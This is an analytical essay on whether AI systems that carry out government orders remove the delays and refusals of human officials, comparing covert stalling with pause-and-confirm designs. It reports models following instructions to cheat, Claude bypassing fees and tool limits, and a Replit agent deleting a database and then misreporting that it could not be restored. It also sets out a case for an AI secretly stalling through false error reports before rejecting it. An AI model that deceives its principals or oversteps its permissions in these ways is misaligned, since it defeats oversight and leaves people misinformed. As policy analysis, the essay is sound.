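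The British list doesn't settle the question either, because a direction exists only when the minister has confirmed the decision. If a minister listens and drops the plan, there is nothing to publish. The list therefore contains only the objections that failed, which is the reverse of the problem with memoirs, whose writers remember the orders they stopped. The Institute for Government (2021) says that ministers who receive such warnings normally choose another option. If that is right, officials change many more decisions than the list suggests. Prospect's *No minister* points out that nobody knows how many directions officials have avoided through skilful persuasion.

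Some of those failures reflect a difference of values that a minister is entitled to settle. In 2022 the housing secretary, Michael Gove, put £27 million towards fire alarms for buildings whose leaseholders were paying for round-the-clock patrols because of fire risks. His permanent secretary, Jeremy Pocklington, had warned that the plan failed the value-for-money test. Gove replied that it was the quickest way to end a scandal, according to Inside Housing's *Gove wins battle for extra £27m for fire alarms*. Both men's reasons were published, so readers could judge between them, which nobody could do with the Pentagon's reasons for withholding Tariq Ba Odah's medical file.

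Heaton's objection did not save the money, but his letter put the ministers' names on the decision and left a dated account of what they knew, which the auditors and MPs could use within months. It also took very little time. Once the minister confirms the order, however, the official can only comply or resign.

Officials must also be willing to start the procedure. According to Prospect, asking for a direction may damage a permanent secretary's career, while ministers rarely suffer for giving one. Officials had worried about Kids Company's finances since 2002, when the Home Office organised its first rescue. They raised much the same concerns in 2003, 2008 and 2013, and each time the government paid. Foster (2015) reported in *Kids Company* that Heaton told MPs he had considered asking for a direction over an earlier grant. Nobody asked for one until June 2015.

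## What is lost when AI carries out orders

Richard Heaton could object to the Kids Company grant before the money went out because officials had to pay it. Remonstration in Germany and "I obey but do not comply" in Spanish America also began with a person who had received an order and doubted it. An *AI executor*, a system that acts on instructions, can remove that person from the process.

Suppose the health minister in the earlier invented example has an AI that carries out her orders, with access to her department's contracts and email. On Monday evening, while the ambulance report is still on television, she tells it to cancel the dispatch company's contract. The company receives the notice before the programme ends, when nobody has read the dispatch log or found out about the closed road. She can change her mind on Tuesday, but by then some of the company's controllers may be looking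 for other jobs, and its managers can ask for more money to stay.

The argument that she has lost something goes like this:

1. Leaders sometimes give rash orders.
2. Human staff give leaders time to reconsider, because people take a while to carry out an order and sometimes hold it back.
3. AI executors will do neither unless somebody designs them to.
4. So as AI executors take over from staff, more rash orders will take effect before anyone reconsiders.

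The lawyers who have done most to develop this argument worry more about illegal orders than hasty ones, but much the same reasoning applies to both.

### A model of the president in every office

Rozenshtein lists five ways AI could make presidents more powerful: more emergencies, automated law enforcement, mass propaganda, secret military systems that nobody can inspect, and closer control of the executive branch. Closer control would do the most to end slow-walking. He imagines training a model on a president's speeches, posts and executive orders, then routing officials' memos through it to check whether they match what the president wants. From time to time, White House staff would show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct any he disliked.

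In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein called the model an oracle that officials would have to consult before adopting a policy. It would defeat some of the usual ways to delay. The customs officer who writes back to ask about the ships already at sea would have an answer in seconds. But the answer would be a guess at what the president would say, and he might never learn that anyone had asked. If the model had learned from posts he wrote in anger, it could base its answers in thousands of cases on them long after he had calmed down.

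Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are "unstable". He and Goldsmith discussed the second of two American strikes on a boat in September 2025. Trump later said he would not have wanted that strike, but Rozenshtein suspected that he would have ordered it himself if he could have been sure of avoiding bad publicity. If an expert on presidential power can only guess what Trump wanted, a model may not be able to learn it from Trump's public statements.

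O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) set out a research agenda on this concern in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. They explain that human subordinates sometimes resist because the law protects people who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who go along, and people have their own convictions. AI systems face none of these pressures by default, and the three lawyers expect developers to optimise them for obedience unless the law requires something else.

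They also point out that AI executors could finish before a judge had time to intervene. Judge Chhabria could stop the Forest Service's move to Utah because moving a headquarters takes months. Software might cancel ten thousand permits in an afternoon and leave the permit holders to sue for compensation. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign system probing the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system chooses a counterattack under powers that officials delegated in advance and finishes within about three minutes, and the president hears about it at breakfast. Nobody gives a rash order that night, because the important decision came earlier, when somebody wrote the protocol.

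O'Keefe and his colleagues expect AI executors not to leak either, since agencies will need them to keep secrets. Much of the history in this report reached the public because somebody talked or, in Kenworthy's case, left a message in an unlocked drawer. Software can keep better records than people do, and a log of when an order arrived and when the system acted on it would be better evidence than most memoirs. But it would help only if people outside the agency could read it and nobody had deleted it.

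### How much time did people supply?

The first premise is safe, as the nuclear weapons dismissals of 2025 showed, though nobody knows how common such orders are.

The second premise combines people's slowness with their resistance. Much of the check on leaders in this history came from slowness. The crew of the first ship to Mytilene apparently stopped to eat and sleep, and a slow ship carried Caligula's sentence on Petronius. These delays helped without anyone having to be brave or wise. An AI carrying out orders would remove that slowness even if it had all of the staff's scruples.

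Other technology had already removed much of the delay before AI. Rozenshtein notes that Lincoln could send orders to his generals by telegraph. In February 2025, human officials needed only one evening to dismiss hundreds of people who looked after nuclear weapons.

Officials resisted less consistently than the memoirs suggest. Of the 24 requests counted from the Russia investigation, aides slow-walked four and refused eight. Malek did count the Jewish officials at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and few of the civil servants Kucinskas interviewed reported slow-walking anything. AI would therefore mostly replace people who did as they were told. On this evidence, losing open refusals would matter more than losing covert stalling.

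Some orders also need the consent of a particular person. An AI could have written the letter ending the trade agreement with South Korea and given it to Trump within a minute of his request. It could not have removed Mueller, because Rosenstein had to do that. When the law gives a decision to a particular official, as Congress gave the Guantánamo transfers to the defense secretary, that official remains a check even if AI replaces the staff below.

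### People and machines told to cheat

The best evidence for the third premise comes from experiments on dishonesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared how people and AI models responded to instructions to cheat.

In one task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned as many cents as the numbers they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to report the rolls. They gave the instructions to AI models and to 975 other people, and paid the people for following them. In a second task, people earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross.

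Some instructions were to cheat as much as possible, such as by reporting a six every time. People carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of these instructions. Four AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95 percent in the die task and about 60 percent in the tax task. The people who refused mostly reported honestly, although they lost part of their pay by doing so.

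Köbis and colleagues then tried adding warnings. A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. In the die task, the other three still mostly cheated unless the researchers added a flat ban on misreporting to the end of the user's own message. The equivalent in a government would be to attach to the leader's order an instruction not to carry it out.

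The experiments also tested how people give instructions. In one of them, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or handed the job to a simple program in one of three ways.

| How the participant got the rolls reported | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
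| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were much more willing to cheat when they could state a goal without spelling out how to reach it. Some of Trump's requests during the Russia investigation were similarly vague. Admiral Rogers did not take the president's words as an order. An AI given the same wish as a goal might have looked for a way to achieve it, and the president would not have needed to know what method it chose.

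These results only partly support the third premise. The stakes were a few cents, the human agents were online volunteers and not civil servants, and developers have since replaced all four models. The researchers collected only 55 instructions for full cheating in the die task and 76 in the tax task. An instruction to cheat also looks wrong to whoever receives it, while a rash order may look reasonable. Refusing to lie about a die roll shows some scruples, but that is different from delaying an angry boss's order until morning so the boss can reconsider.

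AI systems can also cause the opposite problem by doing more than anyone asked. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which profit-seeking AI agents engaged in insider trading without being told to. If a minister angrily ordered one contract cancelled, such a system might cancel two. It would not be perfectly obedient, but it would still give the minister no extra time to think.

### Anthropic's "many hands"

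The third premise has an exception for systems designed to resist, which the American company Anthropic says it is trying to build. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It argues that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

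This covers only some of the orders in this history. Askell and colleagues list spying on journalists among their examples of illegitimate uses of power, which would include the wiretap Ehrlichman wanted on a newsman. A notice to leave a trade agreement would not qualify, even if it were hasty. Their example of an ordinary disagreement is a programmer who asks for a fix that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude may say so but should then try to do it the programmer's way. An AI that followed that pattern might warn the health minister about her contract and then cancel it.

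A developer's stated intention is also poor evidence of what its models do. Askell and colleagues write that training is difficult and that Claude may not live up to the document, which covers the models Anthropic offers generally. They add that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. The Claude model in the cheating experiments, which Anthropic released well before it published the document, carried out 98 percent of the instructions to cheat fully at dice when it had no added warning. That result measures what a model did, but it proves little about later models or more serious requests.

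Replacing many officials with one model also removes the need to win over each of them. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, political scientist Andrew Peterson (2026) imagines an executive who wants to turn a regulator against his political opponents. In an ordinary agency he has to persuade many officers, who will interpret the rules differently and may talk to the press. Colson's burglary failed in much this way, because Caulfield, a detective he needed, went to Dean. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to respond to an instruction in similar ways. If the developer has trained the model well, they may all refuse, which a human workforce would be unlikely to do. If not, there may be no copy that resists as Caulfield did.

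### Would obedience be an improvement?

Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why any of this should worry people, since voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Part of Rozenshtein's answer was that supporters of one president should imagine the next president having the same power. He also thought that a balance between the president, Congress and career officials might reflect the public's wishes better than one person's will. He admitted that his argument here depends on what one thinks of presidential control in general.

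Past cases make Goldsmith's question a serious one. The CIA kept a poison that Nixon had ordered the government to destroy, and he left office without finding out. The Pentagon withheld a starving man's medical file from the people who might have taken him in. Officials' delay has blocked carefully considered orders as well as rash ones, and having AI carry out orders would remove the delay in both cases.

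AI systems would obey whoever gave them instructions, and that would often be a department. In 1949 Truman wanted the Army integrated, but the Army staff wrote the messages to commanders. If the staff had had AI to carry out their orders, the October message forbidding mixed assignments would have gone out faster. A president gains control only if the systems answer to the White House. Goldsmith suggested that a sensible president might want several AI oracles, including one trained on the views of a trusted defense secretary. The president would then be relying on somebody else's judgement again, one level higher up.

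The dispute depends on how much harm comes from delaying sound orders. In the earlier example with invented figures, delaying every order left the public better off when that harm was small and worse off when it was larger. An AI that carries out orders at once reverses both results, so the public loses 1.55 units per order in the first case and gains 1.3 in the second.

Köbis and colleagues expect people to delegate more once delegating is easy, so leaders would probably give more orders, which would increase the total loss or gain. But AI executors could also reverse some mistakes quickly. The agency that dismissed its nuclear weapons staff struggled to reach them because it had cut off their email, and a better system might have restored everyone's access within minutes. Quick reversal would not be possible after an air strike or, in many cases, after a letter ending a treaty.

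Goldsmith also asked Rozenshtein to assume that the AI would stay within the law. Rozenshtein replied that a lot depended on this assumption. Researchers have proposed "law-following AI", which would refuse illegal instructions, but nobody is sure how to build it, and Congress may never require it. Even a perfect version would have sent the trade letters, since leaving those agreements was lawful.

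### What leaders see before they decide

An AI system might also prevent rash orders by advising leaders before they give them. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (Jason DiNapoli, 2026) argues that Rozenshtein focuses on the wrong end of the chain of command. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, expects the larger change to come from a model that gathers information for the president and advises him in the Oval Office.

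An AI model could have produced Sonny Perdue's map of the states that would lose from leaving NAFTA while Trump was still dictating the letter. DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would change a planned decision because of advice from AI. The figure is self-reported and comes from a company that sells business software, but it suggests some leaders might reconsider more readily for a machine than Nixon did for his staff.

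The adviser might instead tell the leader what he wants to hear. DiNapoli warns of an echo chamber at the top of government, because language models tend to flatter their users. *The Chancellor Trap* (Xuechen Niu, 2026) cites research showing that the models agree with users' stated views even when those views are wrong. Niu thinks this happens because human raters reward answers they like during training. Such a model would have described the letter to Trump as a strong move.

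Niu's larger worry is that AI systems that sort documents and draft recommendations will make the decisions while leaders go on signing them. Niu compares this to Tang China. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, emperors found the civil service too slow for military business and used palace eunuchs to carry orders to commanders. Over time the eunuchs began to decide which reports the emperor saw first and which could wait, and these delays were harder for him to see than the civil service's had been.

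Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable, more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that such governments absorb failures internally, where voters do not see them. They may also have fewer failures, and the data cannot easily separate the two explanations. Niu presents the comparison as a plausibility check, and it can support about that much.

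Peterson describes a related danger in legal review, which unwilling officials have often used to slow orders down. If AI does the reviewing, an impatient official can rewrite a proposal and resubmit it until it passes. In his mathematical model, a government adopts AI review in good faith, but its successor may not share its aims. Beyond a certain point, making the review more consistent and better documented increases the risk, because the successor can learn what gets through. Nobody has yet shown this happening, but it is reasonable to assume that consistent rules are easier to get around.

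### What American agencies use AI for now

Federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI projects. In October 2025 Rozenshtein said that the number of projects involving generative AI, the kind that writes text, had increased ninefold in a year. The number of projects is a poor measure of how much authority they have, because an assistant that summarises meetings and a system that pays benefits can each be one entry.

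DiNapoli's own examples mostly involve sorting and analysis. The Defense Department's Project Maven analyses video, and he says 20 people using it now do work that once took 2,000. FBI software rates the urgency of thousands of calls to its tip lines every day. Generative AI is also spreading through the armed forces, and he expects the recently released GenAI.mil to speed its adoption. In each of these uses, a person still decides what to do next.

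The clearest exception is cybersecurity, where automated systems across the government block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year without human approval. But these systems apply a standing rule to network traffic, which is very different from carrying out a president's instruction to end a contract.

One experiment came closer to monitoring obedience. According to Rozenshtein's lecture, the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model in early 2025 to classify federal employees' replies to mass emails. He was more cautious with Goldsmith, saying he was relying on press reports and did not know how far the team had got. Even if the team finished, the software read officials' answers and did not replace the officials.

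O'Keefe and his colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had yet to transform the executive branch, and that governments are notoriously slow to adopt software. Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build an oracle within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it could not do so across the board, but thought decisions on individual cases would come first. He said officials could already run every asylum application through a model that scores it, and raise or lower the scores to suit the president.

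Using a scoring model to process asylum applications would remove more human judgement than using an AI to send a few letters for the president. An asylum officer who disliked a harsh new policy could apply it slowly, or generously in doubtful cases. A scoring model would apply it to every application on the same day. If the policy turned out to be a mistake, the president could reverse it just as fast, but he would have to notice the mistake first.

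### When a supplier refuses openly

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, shows what can happen when a developer limits what its AI may do for a government. The two sides disagreed over standing policy, and Anthropic stated its position before anyone gave the orders in question. The dispute therefore tested open refusal and gives little evidence of how a leader would respond to an AI that paused a hasty order.

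The US military was already using Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and Anthropic refused two days later. This chronology comes from *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of a later court opinion.

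The department could have simply stopped buying Claude and used another company's model, but on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The label let the department bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On 6 March Hegseth's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

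Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling on Hegseth's decision | Unlawful, and partly retaliation for what Anthropic had said in public | Lawful, by two votes to one |
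| What the judges thought had prompted it | A wish to make an example of the company | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court, without rejecting the California judge's reading of the narrower law, held that a company could be a risk under the broader one even if it meant no harm. The court accepted that the department had skipped steps the law required before an exclusion, but called the error harmless.

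The appeals court's reasons bear on whether governments will tolerate an AI that resists. The department had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. According to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation, and the majority found this reasonable. A more critical account from another firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), points out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version after delivery, though the judges noted that Anthropic had trained the model and could in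 theory push updates.

The department's fear is serious. A commander who loses one soldier's cooperation can turn to another, but if every system in a unit runs on the same model, they could all stop at once. Officials can also fairly object that nobody elected Anthropic to decide which lawful operations go ahead, much as Navarro complained about Cohn. But Cohn secretly took a letter from the president he worked for, while Anthropic stated its terms in a contract, and the department knew what it was refusing.

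Openness did not lead Hegseth to reconsider, and the department did not immediately stop depending on Claude. CNBC reported that it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was still using Claude, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which appears to repost other outlets' stories. He also said that Anthropic barred the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the limits described in the court's opinion.

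Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has tested this estimate. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November. A smaller supplier that relied on military contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

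On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Samuel Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

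Unless the full court changes the ruling, the department can treat a model's refusals as grounds for excluding its maker. A developer that wants military work therefore has a reason to build AI that never refuses, or AI whose reluctance is harder to notice.

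## Should an AI pause and ask, or quietly stall?

A developer could respond to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic by building an AI that never objects to an order but sometimes secretly stalls instead of carrying one out. The main alternative is an AI that pauses and asks for confirmation. Both designs could delay the same order by the same number of hours.

### One order, three designs

In an invented example, a housing minister reads at 11.40 one night that a newspaper has found fraud in her department's rent-support programme, which helps 60,000 households. She tells the department's AI executor to cancel the programme and delete its records. The law allows her to do both. She doesn't know that the newspaper's evidence comes from a single local office with about 40 false claims, or that investigators will need the records to find out who made the claims. The next payments are due at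 6 a.m.

| | Immediate execution | Covert stalling | Pause-and-confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she hears at 11.41 p.m. | The programme has ended and the records are gone | The cancellation is under way | Nothing has happened yet, deletion is permanent, and she must confirm |
| What has happened by then | 60,000 households have received notices, and the records are gone | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7 a.m., when officials tell her about the single office | She can restart the payments late but can't recover the records | She thinks the records are gone, though she could still keep them | She can drop the order, change it or confirm it |
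| A week later, if nobody has raised it again | The programme has ended, as she believes | The programme is still paying, and she believes it has ended | The order is still waiting, and she knows it |

Immediate execution does the most damage here, but if the minister regrets the order at breakfast, she knows it was carried out and what she has to repair. A fast system could send 60,000 apologies within minutes, though some tenants will already have missed a rent payment.

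If the system stalls covertly, she can still reverse her order, but she doesn't know that. At 7.30 she may tell a radio interviewer that she has ended the programme. Tenants who hear her may borrow money or tell their landlords they are leaving, and the finance ministry may promise the savings to someone else while the payments continue. If she then orders the system to restore the records, it must either admit what it did or pretend to restore files it never deleted.

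At 11.41, pause-and-confirm can show her the number of households, the time of the next payment and the fact that the newspaper's evidence comes from one office, but it does not make her calmer. She may read this and go to bed, or confirm in ten seconds without reading it.

### The case for stalling

Leaders often overrule or remove people who object openly. Heaton's ministers overruled him within a weekend. Erik Siebert, who doubted the case against Comey, was out of his job within days. Haldeman noticed that two men who had confronted Nixon quickly lost influence, and he kept his own influence by quietly delaying orders.

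An AI is easier to replace than any of these men. The minister's staff can switch off the confirmation step or buy a model that has none, so she doesn't have to find a willing successor. If leaders who dislike being questioned do this, pause-and-confirm will remain mainly in the offices of leaders who would have listened anyway, and it won't protect the people who need it most.

An AI might also stall better than people have. It could spend the night checking the newspaper's evidence and bring the order back at 7 a.m. with its findings. Larry Higby said Haldeman did much the same with Nixon's orders, bringing them back after a day or two. The minister would have believed something false for about seven hours, but she would still have her records, and many ministers would be grateful.

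The argument for quiet stalling is strongest when the order is monstrous. If a ruler tells an AI to cut off a besieged town's water and it openly refuses, he may use another system, whereas a fault that takes engineers three days to find might give the inhabitants time to escape. If we were certain that the AI would recognise such cases and stall only then, it would be hard to insist on honesty.

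### What goes wrong when the leader does not know

That certainty is the weak point. If the newspaper had understated the fraud and a criminal gang was behind 20,000 of the claims, a stalling AI would go on paying the gang, and the minister would not correct it because she would think the payments had stopped. Nixon similarly believed his order to destroy toxins had been carried out, but the CIA's stock outlasted his presidency.

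Askell and colleagues give several reasons why an AI may misjudge a situation like this. It often lacks the wider context, so it may not know the legitimate reason for a strange instruction or who else is already dealing with the problem. It can't always verify a claim, take time to reflect or consult a colleague. Someone may also be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. In the minister's case, the gang could plant documents suggesting that the cancellation was an attack on the poor.

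An AI's errors can repeat across many conversations. If copies of one model stalled an order in all 200 offices at once, the minister would have no normally working office to compare them with.

Deliberate stalling by software also looks like ordinary failure. Computers lose connections and run out of storage, and large deletions often stop halfway. An AI could delay an order for a week by reporting a false storage error, and engineers might spend that week looking for the fault. Once a department had caught its system doing this, it would have reason to suspect resistance whenever a real fault occurred.

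If the stalling were discovered, the AI would also be replaced, which is what stalling was meant to avoid. Petronius's excuse about the harvest lasted one exchange of letters. A minister who catches her AI in a lie has more reason to replace it than if it had irritated her with questions, and she can no longer rely on anything else it has told her.

An overnight delay can provide most of its benefit without deception. The minister could agree, in a calm moment, that the system will hold every deletion until morning. At 11.41 she would then know that the records still existed and have the same seven hours to think.

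This does not help the besieged town, whose ruler would never agree to such a rule. But developers have to choose how a model behaves before they know who will use it. Askell and colleagues make a similar argument about human control of AI in general. Little is lost by having a model accept correction if its values are good, and if they are subtly bad, correction lets people prevent the harm. Nobody can yet reliably tell which kind of model they have, and a model that secretly stalls hides the evidence that would help them find out.

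The invented figures used earlier for officials' delay show how much depends on the AI's judgement. Suppose each system picks out 80 percent of the rash orders, as the officials did. The stalling system stops those orders for good, so its results match the officials'. The pausing system asks the leader about them, and the leader withdraws half. The table shows the net gain per order.

| Share of sound orders the system also picks out | Covert stalling | Pause-and-confirm |
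|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| 30 percent | −1.7 | +1.7 |

When the AI's judgement is good, covert stalling does slightly better than pause-and-confirm, but the table leaves out the harm done by misleading the leader. When the AI's judgement is worse, covert stalling does more harm than good, while pause-and-confirm loses very little, because wrongly asking about a sound order causes only a short delay.

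### What developers ask of their models

The two developers whose published rules bear most directly on this question both favour openness. Askell and colleagues want Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. They rule out "sandbagging", deliberately giving a worse response while implying that it is the model's best. If Claude declines a task, it should behave as a "transparent conscientious objector". They also tell it not to sabotage tasks from its legitimate principals or secretly withhold effort on them.

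These rules cover most of the techniques officials have used. The faults they list include helping with a watered-down version of a task without saying why, as the agency in the earlier example did when it cancelled the two smallest grants. The honesty rules also exclude technically true statements that create a false impression, so Claude could not tell the minister that the cancellation was with the lawyers if Claude had sent it there only to delay it.

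They leave two gaps. First, Claude must be open about not helping, but it need not give its reasons. If it told the minister only that it would not delete the records, she would know it had refused but would not learn about the single office, so she would have less information with which to reconsider the order. Second, for the gravest orders, which Claude must never carry out, they allow it to refuse either by explaining or by "remaining passive". Their honesty rules would still stop it from claiming to have acted, but a leader might not realise for some time that a passive system had refused.

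It also matters when an AI raises its doubts. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has doubts about rather than stop partway through. If the housing system raised its doubts after sending half the notices, 30,000 of the 60,000 households would believe they had lost their support.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, calls for an AI and its user to agree on a scope before the AI acts on its own. The scope covers which goals the AI may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for the bookings, then asks whether to go ahead. The AI may not go beyond the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope also has a shutdown timer, after which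 the AI stops until somebody confirms a new scope.

For steps that are hard to reverse, OpenAI recommends making backups, doing a trial run and keeping a clear record of each action. When a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. Under the same approach, the housing system would probably suggest archiving the records and suspending the payments. The system should also ask before any high-stakes action if the user may have made a mistake, or if it is unclear where an instruction came from. For example, an order to delete a department's files at 11.40 p.m. might come from a thief with the minister's password.

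OpenAI says an assistant may politely push back, as a conscientious employee would, but should respect the user's final decision. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that the rules also cover incomplete instructions, where the AI has to fill in details itself while carefully controlling the effects of its actions. The minister's order is incomplete in this way because she did not say whether to make the payments due at 6 a.m.

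Some products already ask before acting. On 21 October 2026 Anthropic began testing Claude Duet, an assistant that keeps working while its user is away. It asks before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes data, according to *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha.

### Whether models behave this way

OpenAI says its deployed models do not yet fully follow its rules. Cases in which models acted when they should have stopped are better evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it bypassed a token or fee requirement for accessing data, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American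 government agencies.

Anthropic reported that these actions had minimal effects and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It left out many details to protect the organisations, so outsiders can't judge how clearly anyone had told Claude to stop and ask. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's account of its own product, though a company has little reason to invent incidents like these.

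An earlier case did more damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, said that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. There is no sign that it had a motive for misleading him, but for a while he was as badly misinformed as the minister with the stalling system.

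These cases suggest that telling a model to ask first is not enough. The housing department could instead block the model from deleting records until the minister confirms, using a control the model cannot change. The block would still apply if the model misunderstood its instructions or looked for a way around them.

None of these incidents involved an AI secretly delaying an order it disapproved of, which would be harder to detect. Testers could look for it by adapting the method that Spenkuch and his colleagues used on procurement officers. They could give a model the same deletion task hundreds of times, describing the files sometimes as duplicate invoices and sometimes as the records of a popular welfare programme. If "storage errors" were much more common with the welfare records, they would probably not be accidents. The test would work only if the model did not realise it was being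 tested.

### Approval by habit

Pause-and-confirm also depends on how carefully the person answering reads each request. Suppose the housing system asks the minister for approval 40 times a day to send routine letters, pay plumbers' invoices or move meetings, and she says yes every time. When it asks late one night whether it may delete the records, the request looks like all the others, and she approves it before she has finished reading.

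OpenAI warns that repeated requests over trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically. Askell and colleagues consider it a fault to ask more often than necessary during simple tasks, mainly because it makes Claude annoying and less useful. Both companies therefore have reasons to keep pauses rare, which also makes each pause more effective.

If the leader confirms orders out of habit, pausing could lose its whole benefit. In the invented figures above, pausing gained 2 units per order because the leader withdrew half of the rash orders the system asked about. If she withdrew only one in fifty, the department would still have a complete set of approvals, but the gain would fall to 0.08, less than the 0.095 lost through pausing even when the system questions only a tenth of sound orders.

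A high approval rate does not prove that people approve by habit, because a careful user will approve nearly all of an AI's requests if most of them are sensible. A better test would be to mix a few plainly mistaken requests in with the real ones, disable the actions they would trigger, and count how many people approve them. The department could run this test on its own managers.

The system could also make the important question harder to answer without reading. It might ask the minister to type the number of households affected, or show the deletion on a different screen from the plumber's invoice. These methods would also lose their effect if the system used them every day.

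### Designing the pause

The department first has to decide which orders trigger a pause. Claude Duet's list of sending, paying, signing and deleting is easy to understand, but under it a birthday message would trigger a pause just as 60,000 cancellation notices would. The number of people affected and the difficulty of undoing the action matter more than the type of action. The table gives one possible set of rules for the housing department.

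| Order | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Draft a letter or look up a figure | Acts at once |
| Suspend one landlord's payments for a day | Acts at once, tells the minister and offers to reverse it |
| Cancel a programme | States the effects and waits for her to confirm |
| Delete the only copy of any records | Waits until the next working day, then needs her and a second official to confirm |
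| Block a bank account that thieves are emptying | Acts at once and reports to her and the second official within an hour |

An angry leader can confirm an order at once, so a pause that she can end at will gives her information but not necessarily time to calm down. A minimum wait gives her both. One night is probably long enough for many rash orders. By Kissinger's account, Nixon had dropped the Damascus raid by the next morning, and the Athenians wanted a second debate by the next day. Longer waits mostly delay orders that the leader really wants.

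The system also needs a rule for what happens when the minister does not answer. Under the thirty-day law in the Theodosian Code, a punishment went ahead unless the emperor intervened. With OpenAI's shutdown timer, by contrast, the AI stops if nobody renews its authority. Stopping by default is safer for deletions and mass notices, since little is lost if an order the minister has forgotten is not carried out. It is less safe for orders that protect people, such as a recall of faulty gas heaters, and the department may want those to go ahead if she does not answer.

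The minister does not have to be the only person who can answer. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has required qualified human oversight of decisions affecting health, finances, legal rights, livelihoods or essential services, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Operators must also tell the people affected that AI was involved. Ending rent support seems to fall under this policy. But the policy does not require the qualified person to be independent of whoever gave the order, so a second official whose career depends on the minister may approve as automatically as she does.

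More people can safely be allowed to stop an order than to confirm it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be warier of unverified instructions that loosen its limits than of ones that ask for more caution. By the same reasoning, a junior official could pause the deletion, but an unverified message claiming to come from the minister could not restart it. An official might abuse that power to stall, so the system should tell the minister who stopped the order and let her overrule him.

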